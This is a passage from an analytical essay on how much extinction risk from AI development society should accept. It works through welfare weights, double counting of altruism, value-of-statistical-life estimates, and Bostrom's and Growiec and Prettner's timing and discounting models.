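All five people and Ann fail the effect test because everyone shares the risk. Society might still count what they stand to gain, but give it less weight because pursuing it puts other people at risk.

Economists have used similar adjustments in the study of crime. McDonald (1987), in *Crime and Punishment*, adapts Gary Becker's economic theory so that the welfare of victims, offenders and other citizens can have different weights. Chang cites a suggestion in Shavell's earlier work that "illicit utility", such as the pleasure of battering someone, may not count towards social welfare at all.

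At a 40% risk, Ann gains 52 expected years, Ben gains 20 and Cara loses 15, so the gamble produces a net gain when all years count equally. If each year gained has weight w and Cara's loss has full weight, the total is 72w − 15, which is positive if w is above 15/72 (about 0.21). The table shows how different discounts affect this gamble and the highest risk that society would accept.

| Weight of Ann's and Ben's gains | Total at a 40% risk | Highest acceptable risk |
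|---|---|---|
| 1 | +57 | 59% |
| 0.5 | +21 | 50.5% |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 39.6% |
| 0.1 | −7.8 | 33.5% |
| 0 | −15 | 25% |

A moderate discount makes no difference to the decision at a 40% risk. A complete discount lowers society's threshold to Cara's own, 25%, which gives her a veto. Any discount in between protects her less as more people stand to gain. With 100 people like Ann and one each like Ben and Cara, the gains would total 5,220 years, and the weight on those gains would have to fall below 0.003 before society rejected the gamble.

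The main objection to the discount is that it counts the same harm twice. The total already includes Cara's loss at full weight, so if society also shrinks Ann's and Ben's gains because the gamble hurts Cara, it deducts for her loss again. With a weight of 0.2, the deduction from their gains is 57.6 years, nearly four times Cara's loss.

Chang quotes a similar point from the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who thought people find sadism repugnant because sadists always do harm. In his view, a utilitarian who has counted the harm has already counted what is wrong with sadism. This is doubtful, since many people would condemn a sadist who merely enjoyed watching an accident. The argument is much more convincing when applied to Ann's wish to live, which nobody would object to if it endangered no one.

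The discount also doesn't depend on how large the harm is. At a 25% risk, Cara breaks even, and Ann and Ben together gain 102 expected years, which count in full. At 25.1%, Cara loses a tenth of a year. If that loss is enough to reduce the weight on Ann and Ben's gain to 0.2, the total falls from 102 to about 20.

### When the discount stands for a right

Defenders of the discount can answer that it does not count Cara's loss twice. A thief who steals $100 gains what his victim loses, so the theft is neutral if society simply adds up gains and losses. If society ignores the thief's gain, the theft counts as a loss of $100. This still counts the victim's loss only once, because what changes is the thief's gain, which is left out because he had no right to the money.

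By the same reasoning, society could discount Ann's gain because Cara's life is not Ann's to gamble with, but only if Cara has a right not to be exposed to the risk. Cara's 15 lost years don't establish that right, since Ann would lose 52 expected years if society refused the gamble. The defender has to argue for the right separately, as people who require consent do.

A right of this kind would work better as extra weight on losses that people impose on others, because the protection would then grow with the harm. Counting each of Cara's lost years five times would be just enough to stop the gamble at a 40% risk. At a 25.1% risk, her loss of a tenth of a year would count as half a year, and the total would still be above 101.

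Kaplow and Shavell object to both versions, arguing that when everyone is in the same position, any principle of fairness that changes society's choice makes everyone worse off. Suppose three towns consider three projects. Each project brings one town a gain of 52, another a gain of 20 and the third a loss of 15, and the towns take turns in each role. Together, the three projects would bring every town a net gain of 57. But if society judges each project separately and counts its losses five times, it rejects all three.

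A defender can reply that society should judge the three projects as a package. No town loses from the package, so there is no loss to give extra weight. Supporters of the AI gamble can't say the same to Cara, because if the gamble fails, there will be no later project in which she takes Ann's place.

A right against risk would treat the gamble much as the law treats reckless driving. A man who speeds home to watch a football match need not wish anyone harm, and his enjoyment of the match is innocent, but the law forbids him to speed, whatever his reasons, because it endangers other people. Harsanyi's 1982 rule would exclude the misanthrope's hatred, and Dworkin's would also exclude the mother's love and the successionist's hopes for AI. Neither would exclude the years that Ann, the patient and the founder want for themselves. Anyone who thinks Ann may not gamble with Cara's life therefore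 has to object to exposing Cara to the risk, not to Ann's wish to live.

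## Does counting concern for others count some people twice?

Dworkin's rule counts Ann's wish to live but not her love for Cara. One argument for leaving out her love is that Cara's own wish to live already puts Cara's life into the total, and Ann's love seems to count it again. This argument doesn't depend on hostility or prejudice. Dworkin called including Ann's love double counting, but Hart denied that it was. Simple algebra shows how much weight each person gets if concern for others counts.

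Suppose that each person's utility is their own welfare plus a share of everyone else's. For person i,

Uᵢ = Wᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼWⱼ

Here Wᵢ is person i's own welfare, the sum runs over everybody else, and aᵢⱼ measures how much person i cares about person j. A value of 0 means indifference, and a value of 1 means caring about the other person as much as oneself. Adding up all the utilities and gathering the terms for each person's welfare gives

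U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ = Σⱼ (1 + Cⱼ)Wⱼ

where the sum now runs over everyone, and Cⱼ is all the care that other people have for person j. Each person's welfare therefore gets a weight of one plus the care they receive. A child whose two parents each love her as much as themselves has a weight of 3, and an orphan whom nobody loves has a weight of 1.

The table applies this to Ann, Ben and Cara. If one of them cares about another, they care about that person as much as about themselves.

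| Who cares about whom | Ann's weight | Ben's weight | Cara's weight | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares about anyone else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 59% |
| Ann cares about Cara | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50.5% |
| Ann and Cara care about each other | 2 | 1 | 2 | 58.8% |
| Everyone cares about everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 59% |

When only Ann cares about Cara, Cara's years count double. The three then have 198 weighted years without AI and 400 if it succeeds, so the threshold is 1 − 198/400, or 50.5%. If Cara also cares about Ann, Ann's years count double too. Because Ann has the most to gain from AI, this raises the threshold almost to its original level.

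At a 55% risk, these feelings would determine the decision. The plain total is +12 years, so the gamble goes ahead. Counting Ann's love for Cara lowers the total to −18, so the gamble does not go ahead. Counting Cara's love for Ann as well raises the total to +19, and the gamble goes ahead again. Ben's situation is the same in all three cases, but when Ann's and Cara's love for each other is counted, a year of his life counts half as much as a year of theirs.

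If everyone cares equally about everyone, every person's weight triples, so the threshold stays at 59%. The complaint about double counting, like Chang's objection to nepotism, therefore applies only to concern that favours some people over others.

### Ng's distinction between feelings and concern

Ng accepts the complaint but thinks it applies only to some ways of caring about others. He calls it "minding" when other people's welfare makes someone happy or unhappy, as when a person feels bad about suffering in Africa. He calls it "concerning" when someone would help others even if doing so made them less happy overall. Ng would count minding, because it affects the person's own welfare, but not concerning.

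In his example, two people have welfare of 2 and 7 under one policy and 6 and 2 under another. The first policy has the higher total, 9 against 8. Even without comparing totals, anyone who thinks it doesn't matter which person gets which amount should prefer the first policy, since 7 and 2 is better than 6 and 2. But suppose the second person cares half as much about the first person's welfare as about her own. If society adds up utilities instead of welfare, the first policy scores 10 and the second 11, so her concern reverses the choice.

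The result is odd because she still prefers the first policy, by 8 to 5. Her concern only weakened her opposition to the second policy, yet the second policy then came out ahead in the sum.

Ng argues that somebody's concern for the first person doesn't justify counting him 1.5 times. Ng gives the example of laws against parental neglect, which should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents', but not more.

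Some economists told Ng that bare concern can't exist, because anyone who makes a sacrifice must be happier for having made it. He answers with a thought experiment in which the Devil gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. One sends you to a paradise and everyone else to hell. The other sends you to a very slightly worse paradise and everyone else to a pleasant country. You'll forget everything once you press, so you'll feel neither guilt nor pride. Ng thinks most people would press the second button and accept slightly less happiness for the sake of others.

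Counting feelings still favors people whose deaths would cause more grief. Ng imagines drawing lots to decide which of two similar women must die. One has no close friends, while the other has many relatives who love her and would suffer greatly. He expects most people to hope that the second woman survives, and he denies that counting her relatives' suffering is double counting. So a friendless person still counts for least under his rule, but only by the difference in grief.

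Ng's distinction gives a strange result when everyone shares the risk. A mother's grief counts if her daughter dies in a road accident, but if AI kills them both at once, only any fear the mother felt beforehand counts. Her wish for her daughter to live may be her strongest reason for rejecting the risk, but Ng would class most of it as bare concern and leave it out.

### What a parent stands to lose

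The mother could object that this misdescribes her loss. When her daughter dies, the mother suffers a loss of her own, separate from her daughter's loss of life. On this view, society can count both losses without counting either one twice. The mother's loss looks like a repetition in the algebra because the algebra defines her welfare without her daughter and adds her concern afterwards.

Ng can agree that a mother loses something when her daughter dies, as long as the mother suffers. The disagreement is about losses that people never feel. Suppose the daughter dies abroad and the mother dies before the news arrives. Ng thinks happiness is the only thing that is good in itself, so he has to say that the mother lost nothing. Many parents would say that her life went worse because the person she had devoted it to was dead.

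To defend his view, Ng imagines future computers that have preferences but no feelings, and says their preferences clearly wouldn't count morally. That is plausible, but it supports only the claim that a being must have feelings to matter. It doesn't follow that nothing except feelings can matter to a being that has them.

So the mother does have something of her own at stake, and counting it is not simply an arithmetic mistake. But her argument implies that people count for more when others love them. That is hard to defend when a hospital has one dose of medicine and must choose between a loved child and an orphan. It is somewhat easier to defend when everyone lives or dies together, because nobody can use the extra weight to save the loved child and abandon the orphan. The extra weight can still affect the decision when some people have more to gain or lose than others.

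### Why some concern adds nothing to the case for safety

Economists faced the same problem in working out how much governments should spend on saving lives. Their usual measure is the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Andersson and Lindberg (2008) explain in *Benevolence and the value of road safety* that conventional analysis considers only how much of their own wealth people would give up for their own safety.

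People will also pay for the safety of others. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. If governments added what people would pay for others' safety to the value of a life, they would have reason to spend several times as much on safety.

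Bergstrom uses an example to show why this can be a mistake. Two friends, Alice and Bob, are thinking of renting a bigger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for the study and Bob $100 for the lounge. Each would also pay $50 for the other to have their room. The benefits appear to come to $300, which is more than the extra rent. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and loses $25. Alice cares about Bob, so his loss makes the move even worse for her. Their mistake was to count Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but not her regret at his share of the rent.

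The same reasoning applies to safety, but only if people care about each other's money as well as survival. A *pure altruist* cares about other people's overall welfare as those people judge it, and so respects how they trade safety against other things. A *safety-focused altruist* cares only about other people's safety.

Suppose two people could each pay $100 for a measure that protects both of them, and each values their own added safety at $80. In the table, the pure altruist gives the other person's net gain or loss half the weight of their own. The safety-focused altruist gives half weight to the other person's safety and none to what the other person pays.

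| | Own safety | Own payment | Concern for the other person | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern | +$80 | −$100 | $0 | −$20 |
| Pure altruism | +$80 | −$100 | −$10 | −$30 |
| Safety-focused altruism | +$80 | −$100 | +$40 | +$20 |

At $100 each, the measure costs more than the $80 it is worth to each person, and pure altruism makes it look a little worse. At $60 each, both people would gain $20, and pure altruism would make it look a little better. Pure altruism therefore doesn't change which prices are worth paying. Safety-focused altruism does, because it raises the measure's value to each person from $80 to $120, so both want it even at $100.

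Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety*, showed that a government should take full account of what people would pay for others' safety if, and only if, their concern is exclusively safety-focused. Most people's concern is probably a mixture, and Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extended the analysis to a wider range of cases. Long (2013), in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, sets out the resulting formula for concern within families. It multiplies the ordinary value of a life by

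(1 + k × s) / (1 + k × m)

where k is the number of relatives someone cares about, s is the weight they give to each relative's safety compared with their own, and m is the weight they give to each relative's money. If s and m are equal, the concern is pure and the multiplier is 1. In the two-person example, s is 0.5. The multiplier is 1.5 if m is zero, and 1.2 if m is 0.25. In the last case each person would value the measure at $96, slightly too little to justify the price.

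Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, also held that governments should add up only private values. Bergstrom reports that the economist Michael Hanemann disagreed because he thought a valuation based on altruism was as legitimate as any other. The argument about Alice and Bob partly answers his objection. It counts their affection in full, on both the cost and benefit sides, whereas a filter would exclude it as illegitimate. Counting their affection this way doesn't change which rents are worth paying.

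### When the result holds

What other people pay for a project also affects how much an altruist values it. *On Misrepresentation of Altruistic Preferences in Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johansson and Kriström, 2021) shows that if everybody pays exactly what the project is worth to them, a pure altruist values it the same as an egoist would. Other people end up no better or worse off, so the altruist's concern for them doesn't change how much he or she values the project.

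If everyone pays the same amount instead, the altruist's answer changes. In one numerical example, two people each have an income of 20,000, and a project is worth about 198 to the altruist and 394 to the other person. The altruist would agree to a common charge of up to about 264, because the other person would pay less than the project is worth to them. If the other person valued the project less than the altruist does, the altruist would accept only a lower charge.

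Bergstrom's more general result concerns the direction of small changes, such as whether to provide slightly more or less of a public good. It assumes pure altruism, and that each extra unit of the good brings less benefit and costs more than the last. It also assumes that no transfer of money between people would make everyone happier. If a rich father and his poor daughter would both be happier after he gave her some money, the result assumes he has already done so.

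For larger projects, the result holds in one direction only. If private benefits exceed the cost, some way of dividing the cost leaves everyone better off. If the benefits fall short, everyone might still want the project, because some people would accept a loss for the sake of those they love. The parent who wanted to make a sacrifice for her sick child is an example, since both of them wanted a gamble that lowered their combined well-being. She can't transfer her health to her child, but if money were all that mattered, she could already have given some.

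The AI gamble doesn't meet these conditions either. A 40% risk of death is not a small change, Ann can't give Cara any of her years of life, and nobody could compensate anyone after an extinction. So Bergstrom's theorem doesn't show that society may ignore concern for others when it decides about AI.

The difference between the two kinds of concern still matters. When everyone felt pure concern equally for everyone, the threshold stayed at 59%. Suppose instead that Ann, Ben and Cara's concern for one another covers only losing the years they would have had without AI, and that they care about the others' years as much as their own. The 123 years that the three would have in total without AI now count three times, while the 177 extra years that AI could bring count only once. The threshold falls to about 32%.

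This happens because safety-focused concern leaves out what the other person wants. Ben would accept a 40% risk for the chance of a longer life, but a sister who cared only about his safety would count the danger to him and ignore what he hoped to gain. Safety-focused concern therefore adds the most to the economic case for safety while giving the least weight to the wishes of the people it protects. In the two-person table, both people want the measure, so ignoring their concern would leave each with something they like less. The case for giving concern less weight is much stronger when Ben wants to go ahead and his sister wants to stop him for his own good.

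### What people care about in practice

Andersson and Lindberg tried to separate the two kinds of concern in a 1998 postal survey in the Swedish city of Örebro. They asked some people whether they would pay for a device to protect a relative or friend from death or serious injury in traffic. Between 19% and 24% said yes. They then asked those who said yes whether they would instead buy a voucher of the same price, which the relative or friend could spend on anything. Only 2.7% to 4.3% of those surveyed would have bought the voucher.

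In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) let people make real donations of money or nicotine patches to a smoker with diabetes. The smoker was willing to pay something for patches, but less than the market price, so by his own reckoning he would have been better off with the money. Yet when people could give both, more than 90% of their donations were patches.

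These results suggest that people's concern for others is mostly about safety, but both tests may understate how common pure altruism is. Someone who cares a great deal about a friend's safety and a little about the friend's money will choose the device and refuse the voucher, just like someone who doesn't care about the money at all.

A Danish experiment found clear signs that people consider what others have to pay. Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, asked people how much tax they would pay for road improvements that would save lives. One group was told that every other person would pay exactly what the improvements were worth to that person. This group was willing to pay 35% to 40% more than people who weren't told this. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues think the people who weren't told held back because they didn't want to force others to pay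 too much. A third group, which had to guess what most Danes would choose, gave answers that implied much lower values. People apparently underestimated how much other Danes cared about safety, and so held back more than they needed to.

Long measured both kinds of concern in the same people. He asked 496 Americans to divide ten safety devices between themselves and another person, such as a relative, a colleague or a stranger. Each device would cut the recipient's risk of death over the next decade by 1 in 1,000. They also divided ten lottery tickets, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $25,000. On average, they gave away 4.3 devices and 2.8 tickets. From this, Long calculated that people's concern for others' safety was about 2.2 times their concern for others' money.

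Long was much less successful when he tried to turn this into a multiplier for a whole society. He simulated networks of families, friends and strangers 25 times. The middle estimate was 7.3, but six of the 25 were negative, which would mean that kindness made people willing to pay for somebody's death. Long called such results nonsensical and advised substantial caution. The simpler ratio of 2.2 is more believable. In the family formula, the multiplier can't exceed that ratio, however many relatives someone has.

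### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life to AI, starting from the roughly $10 million per life that US government agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). The figure is high because it reflects the value of a person's whole remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more, while output is an annual figure.

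Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer, not how much risk to accept. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then about 16% of output each year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged about 8%. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

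Jones calls this calculation selfish, and it does leave out most concern for others. It puts no value on future generations, though a separate version gives them a modest weight, which raises spending in the main case to almost 30% of output. It also leaves out what people would pay to protect one another. Dickie (2018), in *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life*, notes that agencies in the United States, Canada, the European Union and Britain routinely use values that assume self-interest. *The Value of Human Life* criticizes this practice because it ignores safety-focused altruism.

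How much Jones's $100,000 leaves out depends on the kind of concern people have for each other. If that concern were pure and the economists' conditions held, the figure would already be right. If concern for others' safety is 2.2 times as strong as concern for others' money, the family formula would raise the figure to at most $220,000.

The $10 million may already include some concern for others. Economists estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. A miner may demand more because she worries about what would happen to her children if she died. If so, her wage reflects her concern for them as well as her wish to live. She wouldn't have that worry about an AI catastrophe that killed the whole family, but she would have the worse fear that her children would die too.

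Young children don't fit easily into a method based on what people will pay for their own safety. Cara is five and has no money or wages, so economists would have to ask her parents. In the Örebro survey, mothers valued a child's safety at two to three times what other people would pay for their own. If society left out the parents' concern to avoid counting Cara twice, this method would not count her at all. A government can avoid the problem by giving every life the same value. Ann and Cara would then each count for $10 million, although without AI Ann has 8 years left and Cara has 75. Long reports that the US Office of Management and Budget has advised agencies not to adjust for age.

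## Does ignoring concern for others raise or lower the accepted risk?

Counting only what people want for their own lives can raise or lower the risk society accepts. Jones's calculation suggests that leaving out concern for others leads society to accept too much risk, because people who care about one another's safety would pay more for it. But some people want superintelligence to exist for reasons unrelated to their own lives, and ignoring their wishes makes society more cautious.

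### Two opposite results

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara together value humanity's continuation as much as 300 years of their own lives, and that humanity will certainly continue without AI. Refusing the gamble gives them the 123 years they have left plus the 300, or 423. If AI succeeds, they get 300 years of life plus the same 300, or 600. If it fails, they get nothing. Going ahead is better when

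(1 − p) × 600 > 423, which is the same as p < 1 − 423/600, or 29.5%.

If society counts only self-regarding preferences, the 300 drops out of both sides. The threshold then returns to 1 − 123/300, or 59%, so ignoring people's concern for humanity doubles the risk society would accept.

Now suppose that none of them cares whether humanity continues, but Ben wants superintelligence to exist. He values its creation as much as 200 years of his own life, regardless of who survives. Refusing still gives the three of them 123 years in total. Going ahead gives (1 − p) × 300 + 200, which is at least 200 even if AI is certain to kill them all (p = 1). Any risk is therefore acceptable if Ben's wish is counted, and ignoring it lowers the threshold to 59%.

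| Wishes that count | Value of refusing | Value of going ahead | Society's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own years only | 123 | (1 − p) × 300 | 59% |
| Own years and humanity's continuation | 423 | (1 − p) × 600 | 29.5% |
| Own years and superintelligence | 123 | (1 − p) × 300 + 200 | Any risk |
| All of these | 423 | (1 − p) × 600 + 200 | 62.8% |

When both wishes count, they nearly cancel out. If the project goes ahead at a 59% risk, the three lose an expected 177 of the 300 years they attach to humanity. Ben's wish is worth 200 years, slightly more than that loss.

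Only strong concern for humanity brings the threshold very low. If people value humanity's continuation at a total of H life-years, the threshold is 177/(300 + H). If each person values it at 10 years, the threshold falls only from 59% to 54%. Each person would have to value it at 490 years to lower the threshold to 10%, and at 2,850 years to lower it to 2%, which Aaronson named as his own limit.

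The calculation also assumes that humanity is safe without AI. If it isn't, and a successful AI would make it safe, concern for humanity becomes partly a reason to go ahead. With a total value of 300 years, this concern lowers the threshold only if humanity has more than a 41% chance of surviving without AI. At a 20% chance, it would raise the threshold to 69.5%. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, as Growiec and Prettner report them, put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI responsible for about 10 percentage points. That leaves roughly 7 points for everything else, or a 93% chance of surviving without AI. The threshold would then be 33%, so on Ord's figures concern for humanity still favours caution, at least over this century.

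### Whose interests favour haste

People's interests conflict even when each person considers only their own. Bostrom's argument that old, sick and poor people have less to lose depends partly on how long people can wait. A healthy 20-year-old can wait to take the risk until safety research has lowered it, but a dying patient can't.

Many economists give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, an approach called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for an early launch. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, so their people might have more years to lose. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap is smaller when he compares the average years people have left, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer.

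The effect depends on what makes someone worse off. If people are worse off when they have few years left, Ann has the strongest claim, and counting her years double raises the threshold from 59% to 67%. If they are worse off when they have lived only a short time, Cara has the strongest claim, and counting her years double lowers the threshold from 59% to 50.5%.

Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He thinks their claims to it are equally strong or, if anything, that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

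He finds it more plausible to compare people's total lifespans. In rich countries, he expects people who are now about 80 to have the shortest lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. Giving extra weight to short lives would then also favour an early launch, though high infant mortality makes the result less clear in poor countries.

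An aggregator that counts only self-regarding preferences can include weights like these, because the weights reflect society's view of fairness and not how Ann and Cara feel about each other.

### Does care between generations cancel out?

Bostrom concludes that concern for relatives might come to "roughly a wash". A grandmother may want AI to come later for her grandchildren's sake, but he points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents, and may want it sooner for their elders' sake. He is no more certain about friendship, since very old people have outlived many of their friends and very young people haven't yet made many.

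This fits the earlier example, in which equal love between Ann and Cara left the threshold at 58.8%. But if Cara cares half as much about Ann as Ann cares about Cara, the threshold falls to about 55%. Bostrom also identifies a small effect in favour of waiting. If society gives extra weight to old people's wishes because they are worse off, it indirectly gives extra weight to the people they love, who are mostly younger.

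Häggström objects that this argument covers only people alive today, whereas he also cares about future generations. This is a good objection because the cancellation depends on people caring about each other. People not yet born cannot want an earlier launch for Häggström's sake, so nothing offsets his concern for them.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of his paper, Bostrom agreed that people may want the world not to end, and said he had "lamely" set that question aside.

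Readers disagreed about how much people care about posterity. One argued that falling birth rates and rising emissions suggest that people care little, and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked most simply, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. He added that caring less about future people than about present ones is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right about that difference, but the first reader's evidence still matters, because weak concern for posterity would lower the accepted risk only slightly.

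### What people's answers include

The table lists Bostrom's reasons why people's stated preferences may depart from self-interest. For each reason, it adds the likely effect and whether an aggregator that counts only self-regarding preferences would exclude it.

| Reason an answer may differ from self-interest | Likely effect on the accepted risk | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual beliefs about the danger or the benefits | Either | No |
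| Beliefs about matters outside Bostrom's analysis, such as theology | Either | No |
| Love for particular people | Either | Yes |
| Concern for possible future generations | Usually lower | Yes |
| Hope of glory, profit or influence | Higher | No, if the person wants these for themselves |
| A mistake about one's own interests | Either | No |
| The wish to give a respectable answer | Probably lower | No |

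Excluding other-regarding and impersonal preferences would remove people's concern for future generations, which usually favours caution, but still count their hope of profit, which favours haste. If the effects of love between generations roughly cancel out, this will probably raise the accepted risk, unless many people share Ben's wish for superintelligence.

Häggström anticipates that a defender of Bostrom's approach might say people who refuse even a small risk misunderstand what they want, and would accept more if they thought clearly about living for centuries. He calls this reply a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose trying to give people much longer lives when that carries a 95% chance that AI kills everyone. The reply may be fair to someone who has never considered what another thousand years could be like, but it gives no reason to ignore someone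 who has and still cares more about humanity's future.

### Why selfish people would launch sooner

People who care only about themselves would also accept more risk when they have the option of waiting. Bostrom cites a simple timing model by Binder (2021), in which every year of delay carries a background risk of disaster but gives researchers time to make AI safer. Suppose the background risk is r a year and research removes a fraction g of the remaining AI risk each year. If the AI risk is now q, a little more waiting costs r × (1 − q) in lost chances of success and gains g × q. It is best to launch when these are equal, which happens when

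q = r / (r + g).

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would set r equal to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, this person would wait until the AI risk had fallen to about 1%.

Someone who cares only about their own survival would use their own yearly risk of death as r. For Ben, who has 40 years left, that is about 2.5% on average, so he would launch at an AI risk of 20%. The same formula gives about 12% for Cara and 56% for Ann, assuming each person's yearly risk is constant. A selfish person's r is always higher than humanity's, because that person could die from extinction or from many other causes. Selfish people should therefore accept larger gambles than people who want humanity to survive.

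Altruism towards the living doesn't have the same effect. Someone who cared equally about everyone alive today, but not about future generations, would use the average death rate and launch at about the same point as Ben. Bostrom's timing model starts from that average. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch under his model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

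A reader of Bostrom's LessWrong post reran this model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and the same rate of safety progress, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, which cut life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall by about two-thirds, from 19% to about 6%.

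The reader called the method crude because it simply finds the latest launch date at which people would lose a tenth of their life expectancy. It also assumes that people would agree to give up that much. Still, the calculation suggests that when success would bring centuries of life, even people who put their own interests first could accept a long delay.

### Dying together and dying separately

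An aggregator that counts only self-regarding preferences also ignores whether people die together. As with the two coin tosses for Ann and Cara, it ranks a single toss that decides whether all eight billion people live or die equally with a lottery that is certain to kill four billion of them, even though the toss has a 50% chance of ending humanity and the lottery has none.

The same applies if each person's survival depends on a separate coin toss. About half of all people would die, but the chance that all eight billion would is negligible.

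Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara represent a large population with the same mix of ages and the same concern for humanity's continuation. If the danger from AI struck each person independently, and the survivors could rebuild, humanity would continue whether or not society took the gamble. The 300 years they attach to its continuation would then not affect their choice, and they would accept a risk of up to 59%. If everyone would survive or die together, they would accept only up to 29.5%. Counting only their self-regarding preferences gives a limit of 59% in both cases.

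The reader who reran Bostrom's timing model also used this difference to attack the 97% threshold. Under the simple go/no-go model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader expected nearly everyone to find the certain killing horrifying. But anyone with even a slight concern for future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the 3% who survive the killing could have descendants. The reader suggested choosing whole groups of relatives and friends together, to answer the worry that a lottery for survival would separate families.

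Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes are equally good by some measure. A lottery would also leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

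The reader answered that launching at a high risk can still be best in Bostrom's more complicated models. In Bostrom's first timing model, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%.

Bostrom's reply weakens the comparison with mass killing. Much of the horror of the second deal comes from picking people out and killing them, so that horror doesn't necessarily apply to a risky launch. A launch would still endanger people who refused it, though. His reply doesn't affect the point about descendants. Someone may think the lottery is a terrible crime and still believe that a shared risk of extinction involves a loss that adding up individual survival chances leaves out.

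### Why people might fear extinction more than their own deaths

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model people who face a yearly risk m of dying individually and a yearly risk M that humanity ends, to try to explain why people might treat the two risks differently. A selfish person multiplies the value of each further year by (1 − M) × (1 − m), the chance of still being alive to enjoy it. Both risks lower this value in the same way, so a selfish person doesn't distinguish between them.

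Someone who cares as much about their family line as about themselves would multiply by (1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, only 1 − M remains, because new children make up for individual deaths but nobody is left to have children after an extinction.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's point of view. A child inherits only about half of each parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death. The table shows how much less a benefit counts if it comes a year later. It starts with an individual risk of 2.5% and an extinction risk of 0.1%, then raises each by one percentage point. It assumes a constant population, and the gene's row sets the paper's inheritance parameter to one half.

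| Point of view | Starting discount | Individual risk one point higher | Extinction risk one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 2.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Family line | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Gene | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner conclude that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of its extinction. They draw on the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that evolution should make creatures more averse to risks that strike everyone at once than to equal risks that strike individuals separately. Their argument explains how this aversion could have arisen, but it doesn't show that people have it or that they ought to.

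Caring about descendants doesn't always lead to caution. Growiec and Prettner find what they call a paradox: when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more heavily and so have less reason to invest in it, including in measures against extinction. The exception is a measure that people expect to work, because they can lower their estimate of the risk when they approve it.

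### Keeping some concerns and excluding others

A cautious person might exclude malice, the hope of glory and Ben's wish for superintelligence but keep concern for posterity, which gives a threshold of 29.5%. An AI enthusiast could exclude concern for posterity and keep Ben's wish, and would then accept any risk. One critic on LessWrong complained that Bostrom's choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". The same complaint applies to anyone who chooses which preferences to count by looking at the threshold they produce.

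Bostrom's defence was that he was working out what one perspective implies. He said he wouldn't endorse that perspective as the correct view all things considered, but that it might have a place in a more complex one. Anyone who proposes to exclude some preferences from a public decision needs a stronger defence. They need reasons that make sense apart from AI, and they have to accept the results even when those results support the opposite conclusion.

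Excluding malicious preferences meets this standard. Harsanyi's argument that morality rests on goodwill had nothing to do with AI, and it also rules out hostile reasons for caution. If a man opposes AI because he hopes his sick neighbour will die before anyone finds a cure, his hope should not count.

Double counting is a separate reason to give less weight to concern for the living while keeping concern for posterity. Adding Ann's love for Cara may count Cara twice, since Cara's own years are already in the total, but this problem doesn't arise for people who don't yet exist, because their years aren't in the total. Counting what the living want for posterity also avoids having to settle first whether we owe anything to people who may never exist, which philosophers dispute. The drawback is that future people's weight then depends on how much the living happen to care. Society could avoid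 this by considering future people's interests directly, but there could be so many of them that their interests would swamp everyone else's.

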